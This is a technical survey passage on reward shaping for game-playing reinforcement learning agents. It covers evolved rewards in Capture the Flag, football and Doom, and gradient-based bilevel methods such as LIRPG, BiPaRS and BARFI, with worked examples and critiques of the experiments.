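Suppose A has a rating of 1,200 and B one of 1,300. B's team should then win about 76% of the games. The threshold for copying was 70%, which corresponds to a gap of about 74 points, so A copies B. (Jaderberg and colleagues word the rule as a win probability of "less than 70%", which taken literally would make evenly matched agents copy each other. They presumably meant that the weaker agent copies when the stronger would win at least 70% of the time.)

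A takes over B's network, its table of rewards and its other settings. Each number then has a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. Suppose that only one of the 13 rewards changes, the penalty when the opponents capture the flag. With made-up values for three of the events, the step looks like this:

| Event | A before | B | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| I pick up the flag | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
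| I tag an opponent without the flag | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The opponents capture our flag | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 |

At first A plays exactly as B does, but it trains with a larger penalty for losing the flag. It plays at least 1,000 games before it can change again, which gives the new penalty time to affect its policy. If A learns to defend better and pulls 74 points ahead of B, B may copy A and perhaps raise the penalty again, to −1.44. If A becomes too cautious and starts to lose, it will probably copy another agent, and the larger penalty will disappear.

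Each of the 13 rewards has a 5% chance of changing when one agent copies another, so about half of all copies leave the whole reward table unchanged. In those cases, the agent gets a better network and some other settings, but its rewards are only copied from an existing table. Every change multiplies a reward by 0.8 or 1.2, so no reward can change its sign. If the designers had wrongly rewarded an event that should have been penalized, evolution could have shrunk that reward but never turned it into a penalty.

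The table also includes rewards for a teammate's actions. By changing these, evolution can adjust how much an agent's reward depends on its teammate's success, which the OpenAI team controlled by hand with team spirit. Under the Quake points, a teammate's capture is worth 5 and one's own is worth 6, but evolution could give an FTW agent any ratio.

### How much did the evolved rewards add?

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several simpler versions of the agent to see what each part contributed. One test was fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had to collect as many flags as possible on unfamiliar maps, over 10,000 matches. None of the agents below had trained on fetch.

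| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with reward shaping | Copies of itself | Quake points | 9 |
| PBT with reward shaping | A population | Quake points | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | A population | Evolved | 23 |
| Full FTW | A population | Evolved | 37 |

"Temporal hierarchy" refers to a network with two parts, one that updates its memory at every step and one that does so only every few steps. The second and third rows show the effect of evolved rewards, because both agents had the same kind of network and the same population training, which tuned the learning rate and other settings. Replacing the fixed Quake points with evolved rewards raised the result from 14 flags to 23. The game's scripted opponents, known as bots, also collected 14. The temporal hierarchy made an even larger difference than the evolved rewards.

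The result is good evidence that the evolved tables beat the Quake points, but weaker evidence that evolution made the difference. The Quake points reward only six of the 13 events and never punish anything. The FTW agents had a non-zero reward for all 13 from the start. Some of the improvement may come from this longer list, which people wrote, and some may come from the variety of 30 random starting tables. The comparisons don't include a population with fixed rewards for all 13 events, which would have separated these explanations. Fetch is also an odd test of rewards for a competitive game, since there is nobody to tag or defend against.

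In full matches, the complete system, FTW, earned a much higher Elo rating than its simplest rivals. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), a post that accompanied publication in *Science*, puts FTW at almost 1,600. The agent that trained against itself with Quake points levelled off below the strong human players, and the one that trained only on match results stayed near 500, the rating of a random player. But FTW differed from the agent with Quake points in its population, rewards and network, so the gap between their ratings can't be attributed to the rewards.

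Jaderberg and colleagues tested the agents in a tournament with 40 people with experience of first-person games. A pair of FTW agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. The agents also reacted faster and aimed better: 80% of their tags hit the target, compared with 48% for the humans. To check how much this mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw the game with a delay of 267 milliseconds, similar to human reaction times. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games against these agents.

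Two professional game testers found a weakness in the agents that had not shown up in the win rates. Playing repeatedly on one complex map, the testers mapped the agents' usual routes and planned their own captures to avoid them. After six hours of practice, they won consistently. When the map changed every game, as in training, they won only 25% of games.

### How the rewards changed during training

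Early in training, the agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward became relatively smaller, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the opponents capture the flag both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues also tracked the agents' behaviour, using a program that sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types. Agents often followed their teammates midway through training and then mostly stopped. Towards the end they spent more time defending their base, as the penalty for captures rose.

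This order makes sense because an agent that can't yet find the flag benefits most from a reward for finding it, and defence matters only once the opponents can attack. But the larger penalty may not have caused the extra defending. As the population got better at attacking, defending would have become more useful for winning under either penalty.

The rate of change also suggests that the search through reward tables was fairly coarse. Doubling a reward takes four increases of 20% (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). At a 5% chance per copy, a reward changes four times in about 80 copies on average, and some of those changes will be decreases. Each agent trained for about 450,000 games, so the 1,000-game wait allowed at most 450 rounds of copying. That was enough to double a few rewards, but not to try many combinations of all 13. Much of the early progress probably came from choosing among the 30 random tables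 in the starting population.

Training took two billion steps per agent, or 60 billion for the population, and any saving in learning time has to be weighed against that total.

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge greedy selection as one limit of their method. It favours whatever wins now, even if something else would win more later. Suppose a larger reward for a teammate's success made an agent lose more games for its first 5,000 games, while it learned to cooperate, and win more after that. The agent would copy a higher-rated one long before the benefit appeared, losing both the reward and the policy it was improving. The wait of 1,000 games protects only changes that improve results fairly soon.

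They also found it hard to keep the population diverse. Every copy erases one agent's network, including any unusual style of play it had developed. If most agents descend from the same few ancestors, they no longer face varied opponents, and their reward tables differ only by recent 20% changes. The last problem they name is noisy updates in the inner loop, caused by credit assignment over many steps.

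### The same scheme with other rules

Other teams used the same scheme in other 3D games. Liu and colleagues used it for the two-a-side ball game from the first section. Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Factory*, used it for one-on-one duels in Doom, another first-person shooter. Almost every rule differs:

| | Capture the Flag | Ball game | Doom duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 30 | 32 | 8 |
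| What evolves in the reward | Weights of 13 events | Weights and discounts of 4 rewards | Weights of game events |
| Choice of players for a match | Similar strength preferred | Random | Random |
| When an agent copies another | The other's team would win 70% | It would win less than 47% | It wins less than half as often as the best |
| Chance that a setting changes | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Size of the change | 20% | 20% | A factor of 1.2 |
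| Minimum time between rounds | 1,000 games | 400 million frames | 5 million frames |

In the football game, a much smaller rating gap triggers copying. An agent copies another as soon as it expects to win less than 47% of their matches, which corresponds to a gap of about 21 points. Football results depend a lot on luck, so Liu and colleagues made the ratings change very slowly. A win against an equal opponent adds only 0.05 points, so an agent needs hundreds more wins than losses to build a 21-point lead.

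When an agent in the ball game copies another agent, it always copies the whole network, but it copies each of the other agent's settings with a probability of only one half. It may therefore end up with the other agent's policy and its own old reward weights. This makes it slightly easier for evolution to select good rewards rather than bad ones that happened to be paired with a good policy.

### From chasing the ball to passing it

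The players in the ball game had four rewards: for scoring, for conceding (a penalty), for their own speed towards the ball, and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal. Each had its own weight αⱼ and its own discount factor γⱼ, and evolution could change both. A player's objective was

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \alpha_j \sum_{t} \gamma_j^{\,t}\, r_{j,t}\Big]$$

where $r_{j,t}$ is the amount of reward *j* at step *t*. The separate discounts let a player plan over different periods for different purposes. As a rule of thumb, rewards more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little. With 20 decisions per second, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 5 seconds and one of 0.999 to 50 seconds, which is longer than a match. A single discount factor would have to suit both a goal at the end of the match and a sprint over the next few seconds.

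The reward for speed towards the ball has the same flaw as Randløv and Alstrøm's reward for cycling towards the goal, since a player could keep collecting it by running back and forth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their shaping rewards would produce bad behaviour if badly scaled. They relied on evolution to find suitable weights, since it selects players by their match results.

During training, the reward for running at the ball quickly lost importance, and its discount factor fell, so it affected only the next few moments. The discount factors for scoring goals and for moving the ball towards the goal rose. The penalty for conceding a goal shrank towards zero at first, then grew again near the end. As in Capture the Flag, the players appear to have learned to attack before they learned to defend.

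Their play changed over the same period. Teammates stopped crowding around the ball and spread out. Passes over more than 10 metres became much more frequent, until they were as common as interceptions over the same distance. None of the four rewards paid for passing. Liu and colleagues also set up a test in which one player had the ball, two opponents stood in front of it, and a teammate waited to the left or the right. They counted passes and interceptions over 100 episodes for each position of the teammate:

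| Training so far | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion steps | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion steps | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The less experienced player always tried to dribble past the opponents, wherever its teammate stood. To find out what influenced the players' actions, Liu and colleagues replaced part of a player's observation, such as its teammate's position, with another possible value and measured how much its choice of action changed. The ball's position had the largest effect. After about 5 billion steps, the positions of the other players began to matter more, and the teammate's mattered more than either opponent's.

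These tests show that agents can learn to cooperate without being directly rewarded for it, but not how much the evolved weights contributed. Adding evolution to agents without shaping improved them soon after copying began, at 2 billion steps. Also adding the two shaping rewards let the agents beat a randomly moving team almost from the start. But evolution also tuned the learning rate and other settings in both comparisons, and Liu and colleagues report no run in which the shaping weights stayed fixed while everything else evolved. Players trained with fixed weights might also have stopped chasing the ball once they could score reliably, because goals would then have made up more of their return.

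A trend in a reward weight is weak evidence that the weight mattered. An agent that copies a strong player may also copy rewards that had nothing to do with that player's strength, so a useless value can spread. Liu and colleagues suggest repeating the training to see whether a setting evolves the same way each time. If the setting is unimportant, its path should vary, because other settings determine who gets copied. They repeated one experiment three times. The settings they name as consistent were not reward weights but the learning rate of the part of the network that estimates returns and the strength of a bonus for varied actions.

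Agents with separate discounts reached an average lead of 0.2 goals per match against a fixed set of opponents after 15 billion steps, while agents with a single discount factor needed 35 billion. With further training, though, the agents with a single discount factor overtook the others on this measure.

### When the ranking goes in circles

By a different measure, Elo rating in a tournament among the trained agents, the team with separate discounts and memory in its network ranked highest. The two measures gave different results because the agents faced different opponents in each.

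The fixed opponents were teams A, B and C from the first section, whose results against each other form a circle. Liu and colleagues chose them from ten earlier teams by a method called Nash averaging. It treats choosing a team as a game in which two players each secretly pick one of the ten, and looks for a mixture of picks that no team can beat on average. This mixture contained only A, B and C. An agent's score was its expected goal difference against the three, weighted by their shares of the mixture. Adding a copy of one of the ten teams would not change this score, but it could change an Elo rating. By Elo, B was the best of the ten and A was fifth, so B would be the favourite against A, but A won or drew most of their matches.

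Such circles are a problem for the outer loop as well as for evaluation, because PBT in both of these games copies agents according to their Elo ratings within the population. If most of the population played like C, agents that played like B would rise in the ratings, and others would copy their rewards. Once most agents played like B, those that played like A would rise, and then those that played like C again. The reward weights could keep changing without the agents improving. Liu and colleagues do not report this happening in training, but they conclude from the mismatch between their two measures that the training population was less diverse than the three evaluation teams.

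*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2022), a later paper by some of the same researchers, made the game harder by giving the players humanoid bodies with many joints. Players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and finally trained in two-a-side matches with PBT. The recordings and drills supplied much of the guidance that the simpler players got from shaping rewards, so the contribution of the evolved weights is even harder to isolate.

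### Duels in Doom

Petrenko and colleagues built *Sample Factory* to run large experiments on one computer, and used it to train a population of eight Doom agents. The agents received rewards for kills, damage to the opponent and new weapons, and penalties for dying and for switching weapons too often. Evolution adjusted the weights on these rewards and penalties, using an outer score of 1 if the agent outscored its opponent in a match and 0 otherwise, including for a draw. Each agent trained for 2.5 billion frames, and the eight together gathered about 18 years of game time.

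Every 5 million frames, the program randomly changed settings in the weaker 70% of the population, whether or not those agents had copied another. Petrenko and colleagues describe the copying in two ways. In the main text, an agent copies the best agent if it wins less than half as often as the best agent does. In the appendix, the worst 30% copy randomly chosen members of the best 30%, unless their win rates differ by less than 0.35. The second rule preserves more variety because agents copy from several sources.

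Petrenko and colleagues trained a second population of eight agents against the bots that come with Doom. These agents soon won every match, so the win rate could no longer distinguish good rewards from better ones. They therefore used the number of kills as the outer score for this population. An outer loop needs a score that still varies between agents, and a population that plays against itself has one automatically because its opponents improve as it does.

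The best agent from each population then played 100 matches against the other. The one that had trained against its own population won 78, lost 3 and drew 19. Both agents came from PBT with evolving reward weights and differed in their training opponents and outer score, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of PBT, although Petrenko and colleagues take it as a demonstration that PBT produces more robust policies. Their other explanation, that the losing agent had adapted too closely to one type of opponent, fits the result better. Measuring the effect of evolved rewards would have required two self-play populations, one with evolving reward weights and one with fixed weights.

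## How can gradients tune a shaping reward to the true objective?

Population-based training changes rewards at random and keeps the ones that winning agents used. Gradient methods instead calculate how a small change in the shaping reward would alter the trained policy, and how the altered policy would perform on the task reward. This gives a direction of improvement for every parameter of the shaping reward at once, which makes it practical to tune a neural network with thousands of parameters, whereas population-based training in Capture the Flag tuned 13 event rewards.

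### Why a limited agent may need another reward

An agent with unlimited time, memory and computing power could do no better than to train on the task reward, but real agents have limits and may do better with a different one. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the optimal reward function as the one that leads a particular agent, learning in a given range of environments, to the highest expected score on the designer's measure. The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses the title phrase for the search for such rewards.

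In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a creature lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating counts towards its score. But a thirsty creature can't eat, and thirst returns about ten steps after each drink. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This one led to the most eating:

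| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry creature's reward is 0.04 lower on each step when it is also thirsty, although drinking never counts towards the score. Every reward function that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. When the reward for avoiding thirst was too strong, however, the creatures drank plenty and ate too little. They learned by Q-learning, which would eventually have discovered the use of water from a reward for eating alone. The penalty helped because it sped up learning within their short lives.

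Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The agent is a simulated bird that searches three corridors for a worm. The designer's objective is the number of worms eaten, but the bird may also receive a bonus for actions that it hasn't taken recently in the same place. The bonus made no difference to a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, because its plans always reached the worm, or to a bird that didn't plan at all, because it moved at random whatever its reward. For birds in between, the bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

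In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see the worm until reaching it. With the designer's reward, it ate fewer than 0.00001 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for a bird that moved at random. The best mixture of the two rewards gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating and raised the rate to 0.0745. A bird that remembered where it had already looked managed 0.1153. These rewards change the optimal policy, which potential-based shaping is designed never to do, and the limited bird benefits from the change.

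Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate, which is infeasible for large reward functions. Sorg, Singh and Lewis soon developed a gradient method for planning agents. It treats the reward as an input to the planning calculation and differentiates the outcome with respect to that input. The method learns only the reward and keeps the planner fixed.

### Differentiating through one policy update

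Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn. Their method, LIRPG, has a policy with adjustable numbers θ and a second network with numbers φ, which produces an extra reward for each observation and action. The policy trains by policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. One update with step size α on the shaped return is

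$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J_{\text{shaped}}(\theta,\phi)$$

The new policy θ′ depends on φ, because φ influenced the update. The chain rule then gives the effect of φ on the task return:

$$\nabla_\phi J_{\text{task}}(\theta') = \nabla_\phi \theta' \;\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}}(\theta')$$

The factor $\nabla_\phi \theta'$ measures how a different shaping reward would have changed the update. It is easy to compute because φ enters the update only through the extra rewards that followed each action. The factor $\nabla_{\theta'} J_{\text{task}}$ is an ordinary policy gradient on the task reward, evaluated at the new policy. LIRPG moves φ a small step in the direction of the product and repeats the process.

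Estimating the task gradient at θ′ strictly requires new episodes from the updated policy. To avoid collecting these, Zheng and colleagues reuse the old episode and reweight each action by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it.

In runs of 50 million steps, LIRPG beat the same agent without learned rewards on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. However, LIRPG's result for each game came from the best of up to 24 combinations of two settings, while the ordinary agent used its standard settings, so some of the lead may come from that choice. A second test avoided this problem by using the same LIRPG settings for all five simulated robots, which received their accumulated rewards only every 20 steps. LIRPG improved the performance of four robots and worsened that of the fifth, a four-legged "ant". On three of the five, agents trained on the learned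 reward alone did about as well as agents trained on the learned and original rewards together, which shows that the reward network had learned much of the task.

### BiPaRS: how much of a given reward to use

LIRPG builds its extra reward from nothing. Designers usually have some idea of what should help, even if they can't say how much. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward *f* that a person has written and learn a weight for it in each situation:

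$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + z_\phi(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Here *r* is the task reward and $z_\phi$ is a small neural network. A weight of 1 uses the designer's reward as written, 0 ignores it, and a negative weight reverses it. The method is called BiPaRS, for bi-level optimization of parameterized reward shaping, and it has two objectives:

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{where}\quad \theta = \arg\max_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t + z_\phi(s_t,a_t) f(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

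The outer objective is on the left and the inner one on the right. Hu and colleagues proved that the outer gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\theta(s,a)\; Q(s,a)\big]$$

where *Q* is the expected task return after taking action *a* in state *s*. In words, φ should move so that the policy takes actions with high task returns more often. The difficulty is $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\theta$, because φ affects the policy only by way of training. Hu and colleagues approximate it in three ways.

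*Explicit mapping* gives the weight $z_\phi(s)$ to the policy network as an additional input. The program can then differentiate the network's output with respect to that input, without using any information about training. This approximation takes the least computation, in proportion to the number of weights in φ. But the weight is a function of the state, which the policy already observes, so the network's response to the weight need not match the change that retraining would produce.

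*Meta-gradient learning* differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does, and treats the policy before that update as fixed. With *n* policy parameters, *m* parameters in φ and *N* samples, the computation grows as *N*(*n* + *m*).

*Incremental meta-gradient learning* takes into account that earlier values of φ shaped the earlier policies too. It keeps a running record *h* of how θ depends on φ and updates it after every policy step:

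$$h' = (I + \alpha H)\,h + \alpha A$$

Meta-gradient learning uses only *A*, the direct effect of φ on the latest update. *H* contains second derivatives, which describe how a different starting policy would have changed the same update. Computing *H* exactly takes on the order of *Nn*³ operations. For a simulated humanoid with many joints, Hu and colleagues had to shrink the policy network and drop the term with *H*.

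### A misleading bonus, step by step

Suppose a game lasts one move. Action A has a task reward of 1 and action B has 0, but a designer has mistakenly given B a bonus of 2. With a weight *z* on the bonus, the shaped rewards are 1 for A and 2*z* for B. The policy has a single number θ and picks B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

which is a softmax policy for two actions. At the start θ = 0, so both actions are equally likely, and *z* = 1.

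The shaped return is (1 − *p*) + 2*zp*, and its slope with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*z* − 1). One policy step with α = 1 therefore gives

$$\theta' = \tfrac14(2z-1) = 0.25$$

The probability of B rises to 0.562, and the task return, which is the probability of A, falls from 0.5 to 0.438. θ′ changes by 0.5 per unit of *z*, and the task return changes by −0.562 × 0.438 = −0.246 per unit of θ′. The outer gradient is the product of these two rates, −0.123, so an outer step of size 1 lowers *z* from 1 to 0.877.

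B's shaped reward is still 1.75 at this point, so the policy continues towards B for a while. Repeating the two steps gives:

| Round | *z* before | Probability of B after the policy step | *z* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.12 |

Once *z* is below 0.5, the policy shifts back towards A. Once *z* is negative, the bonus becomes a penalty for B, and the agent learns to choose A faster than it would without shaping, although the mistake has delayed it by ten rounds.

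### Helpful, harmful and mixed shaping

Hu and colleagues tested the same kind of reversal in cartpole, a standard exercise in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The task reward is −1 if the episode ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A helpful shaping reward added 0.1 for each push that brought the pole closer to upright. In the version with two possible actions, PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, levelled off at about 170 steps without shaping and reached almost 200 with it. All three BiPaRS methods kept the weights positive, and two raised the average weight from 1.0 to 1.5 and 1.8. Adding the shaping reward directly, without learning weights, worked as well here.

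They then reversed the shaping reward, so that the agent lost 0.1 for each push in the right direction. In the version where the agent chooses the force freely, agents that used this reward as written never learned to balance for long. Dynamic potential-based advice, the method with the flawed guarantee, also did poorly. Explicit mapping reached 130 steps, and the two meta-gradient methods came close to the roughly 180 steps PPO had reached without shaping. Their weights turned negative, as in the example with A and B. New agents that started with the weights from this test learned faster and ended up better than PPO alone.

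In a third test, the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1. Explicit mapping still reached about 170 steps when the agent could choose the force freely, and all three methods reached 150 when it had two actions.

These results depended on how the experimenters set the learning rate for the weights. They made it 50 times higher in the tests with harmful and random rewards than in the test with the helpful one, so that the weights would quickly leave their starting value of 1. A designer who doesn't know whether a shaping reward is harmful can't choose the rate that way.

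The first two tests didn't need a neural network either. When the shaping reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, an agent using a single adjustable weight for all situations learned faster and better than one using any of the BiPaRS methods. Hu and colleagues therefore made the reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. The single weight then did worse, and BiPaRS did best. So the extra flexibility helps when the quality of the designer's advice varies between situations, but hurts otherwise.

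They also trained five simulated robots with a shaping reward that favoured weak joint movements, which conflicted with moving well. On a one-legged hopper, the meta-gradient methods first reduced the force the robot used, then increased it again, and ended up performing far better than the methods that used the shaping reward in full. These experiments, like those with LIRPG, each had a single agent. They are evidence that an outer gradient can correct a bad shaping reward in a fixed environment, but they don't test whether it can do so among learning opponents.

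### What one update leaves out

A gradient through one policy update measures only the immediate effect of a shaping reward. Greedy selection in population-based training has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it compares agents only after they have trained for a while.

A more basic problem arises when the agent hasn't yet found the task reward. If no match has produced a goal, every task return is zero, so every estimate of the outer gradient is also zero and φ doesn't change. An outer gradient therefore can't replace hand-written shaping at the start of a task with a rare reward. The published tests mostly avoid this problem. An untrained cartpole agent drops the pole within seconds and receives its −1, and LIRPG's robots received their rewards late but regularly. By Vastola and Rajan's distinction, these rewards were sparse in time but not in space, which is the milder form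 of sparsity.

The estimates are also noisy, because they multiply two quantities that each come from a sample of play. In the game with A and B, suppose the program estimates each factor from a single move. The product is zero unless the agent picks B in the first game and A in the second. This happens about 13% of the time in the first round, so about seven in eight estimates would contain no information. Larger samples and better estimates of the return reduce the noise, but they require more play between changes to the reward.

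### Differentiating the end of training

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, avoid the short view by differentiating the *result* of training instead of a step in it. Suppose the inner loop has converged, so that its gradient Δ(θ, φ) is zero. If φ changes slightly, θ must shift so that the gradient is zero again. This condition determines how θ depends on φ:

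$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -H^{-1}A$$

*H* and *A* have the same meaning as in incremental meta-gradient learning. If the running record *h* stops changing, then *Hh* + *A* = 0, which is equivalent to the direct formula. With the direct formula, the program doesn't have to store the path that training took. Inverting *H* would take too much computation for a large network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series of products that are quick to compute. The amount of computation is then proportional to the number of parameters. A version that stored the whole path needed more time and memory with every inner update.

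Their method, BARFI, learns the entire reward and not only a weight on the designer's part:

$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,f(s,a)$$

BARFI also learns the discount factor for the inner loop and penalizes high values. With a low discount factor, an agent can do well on the task only if the learned reward gives useful feedback almost immediately. Without the penalty, a reward that didn't use the designer's advice could be an equally good solution.

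In a grid with 100 points for reaching the goal and a misplaced bonus of 50 for entering the centre, agents can earn more by circling the centre than by finishing. BARFI learned a negative weight there. Gupta and colleagues also compared it with two simpler uses of the designer's reward. The scores are steps of balancing, up to 500, for the pole, and run from 0 to 1 for a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley:

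| Task and designer's reward | BARFI | Added as written | As a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, bonus for good actions | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Pole, bonus for bad actions | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Car, bonus for good actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Car, bonus for speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI's results were always close to the best. When the shaping reward was good, BARFI did slightly worse than simply adding that reward to the true one, because it first had to learn that the shaping reward was good.

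Potential-based shaping does very badly in the last column, but the experiment left out a known correction. The designer's rewards here depended on the action, and Gupta and colleagues state that there is no prescribed way to turn such rewards into potentials. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had prescribed one in 2003, in which the agent adds each action's potential back when it chooses. Without that step, a bonus discourages the actions it is attached to, whether they are good or bad, which matches both results for the pole.

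Gupta and colleagues' mathematical objection is stronger, and it applies to ordinary potentials over states. If each policy update uses the return from the current step to the end of the episode, the shaping rewards in that return telescope to −Φ(*s*), which is the same for every action. Shaping therefore leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but it can change the gradient's variance. A potential close to the true expected return removes noise from the updates, and a poor one adds noise and slows learning. Devlin and Kudenko measured their gains with Q-learning, not policy gradients.

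### When several policies are equally good

The formula for BARFI assumes that the trained policy changes smoothly with the reward, which isn't true in the game with A and B. A fully trained agent always picks A if *z* is below 0.5 and always picks B if *z* is above 0.5. The task return is therefore 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so its gradient with respect to *z* is zero everywhere except at 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both actions have a shaped reward of 1, so every policy is optimal for the inner loop, even though the policies' task returns range from 0 to 1.

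Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, deal with this by adding an entropy bonus to the inner loop, a reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. With a bonus of strength τ, there is exactly one best policy, and it changes smoothly with the reward. In the example, it picks B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2z-1)/\tau}}$$

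For *z* = 1 and τ = 0.5 this is 88.1%, and the task return falls by 0.42 per unit of *z*. The slope has the same sign as the one from a single policy update but is over three times as steep. Yang and colleagues use the structure of the entropy problem to compute such gradients without second derivatives.

However, the entropy bonus changes the problem, so a reward that is best for agents that keep some randomness may not be best for agents that don't. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, let τ shrink towards zero during training. They proved that the policy then approaches the solution of the original inner problem with the most varied behaviour. When several policies tie, the outer loop therefore scores the most varied one. This choice is a convention, and agents trained in the ordinary way may settle on a different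 policy.

Their algorithm also avoids the matrix *H* (the Hessian of the title) by training two copies of the policy, one on the shaped reward and the other on the shaped reward plus a small multiple *w* of the task reward. If the second copy collects a shaping term less often than the first, that term conflicts with the task, and the outer loop should lower its weight. In the example with *w* = 0.1, the first copy picks B 88.1% of the time and the second 85.8%. The difference, multiplied by the bonus of 2 and divided by *w*, gives a slope of −0.45, close to the exact −0.42. A smaller *w* would make the estimate more accurate but would also magnify the noise in the comparison.

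Both copies and the reward update continuously, so no loop has to wait for another to finish. Zeng and colleagues proved that the process converges if the reward changes ever more slowly relative to the policies. The guarantee is weak in practice, because halving the remaining error (the squared size of the outer gradient) may take about 1,000 times as many samples, compared with 8 times as many if τ stays fixed. It also requires second derivatives that never vanish, which rules out exact ties like the one at *z* = 0.5. They tested the method on a small grid and a language model that learned to write cheerful tweets, but not on shaping rewards in a game. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question in adaptive shaping generally how quickly a reward can change before it destabilises the learner.

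### Evolution where gradients are unavailable

Some recent work drops the outer gradient again. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) wanted policies that still work when the physics changes, for example when a robot is heavier or the floor more slippery. Their agents train in one environment. The outer loop receives only a total score from 25 others, with no record of what happened there, so it can't compute a policy gradient for those environments.

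The method, GERS, adds a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings and actions to the task reward. In each generation it draws 60 sets of weights from a probability distribution, trains a policy briefly with each, and ranks the policies by their task scores in the 25 environments. It then shifts the distribution towards the better sets. The best policy of each generation becomes the starting point for the next, as in population-based training. These are the average scores in 100 further environments:

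| Robot | Trained in one environment | GERS | Trained in all 26 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

GERS scored higher than ordinary training on all four robots, but Usaratniwart and colleagues report that none of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for making eight comparisons. With five runs per method, their test could not have given a *p*-value below 0.0079, so no difference could have met the corrected threshold of 0.00625. On the pendulum and the hopper, the *p*-value was this minimum, so every run of GERS must have beaten every run of ordinary training.

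It is less clear that the learned rewards were responsible. GERS trains thousands of policies and keeps the ones that do best in varied environments, which would favour robust policies even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a control with a fixed reward. They also found that the search never settled on a set of weights, because the brief training runs made the rankings unreliable. A full search takes about 490 million steps (100 generations of 60 runs, with 81,920 steps per run), while the ordinary agent trained for 30 million.

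### When other agents learn too

In a game, the outer gradient gets a second part. Suppose φ shapes the reward of player 1, and player 2 learns as well. The effect of φ on player 1's task return is then

$$\frac{dJ_1}{d\phi} = \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_1}\frac{d\theta_1}{d\phi} + \frac{\partial J_1}{\partial \theta_2}\frac{d\theta_2}{d\phi}$$

The last term is the opponent's reaction. If both players update at the same time, this term is zero after one update, because player 2 has adjusted to player 1's old policy, and it appears only from the second update on. LIRPG and the meta-gradient version of BiPaRS would therefore omit it and always tune the reward to the opponents' previous policies.

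Including the reaction doesn't always help. When an agent plays a copy of itself in a zero-sum game, the two terms cancel exactly, so the outer loop still needs fixed opponents for comparison.

Differentiating the result of training is also harder with several players. The formula with *H* and *A* would have to cover all the players at once, and it applies only if all their policies converge, rather than cycling as each player reacts to the others. Even if they converge, the game may have several equilibria, and a small change in φ can move the players from one to another, causing a jump in the task return that no gradient predicts. An entropy bonus that makes a single agent's optimal policy unique doesn't in general make a game's equilibrium unique.

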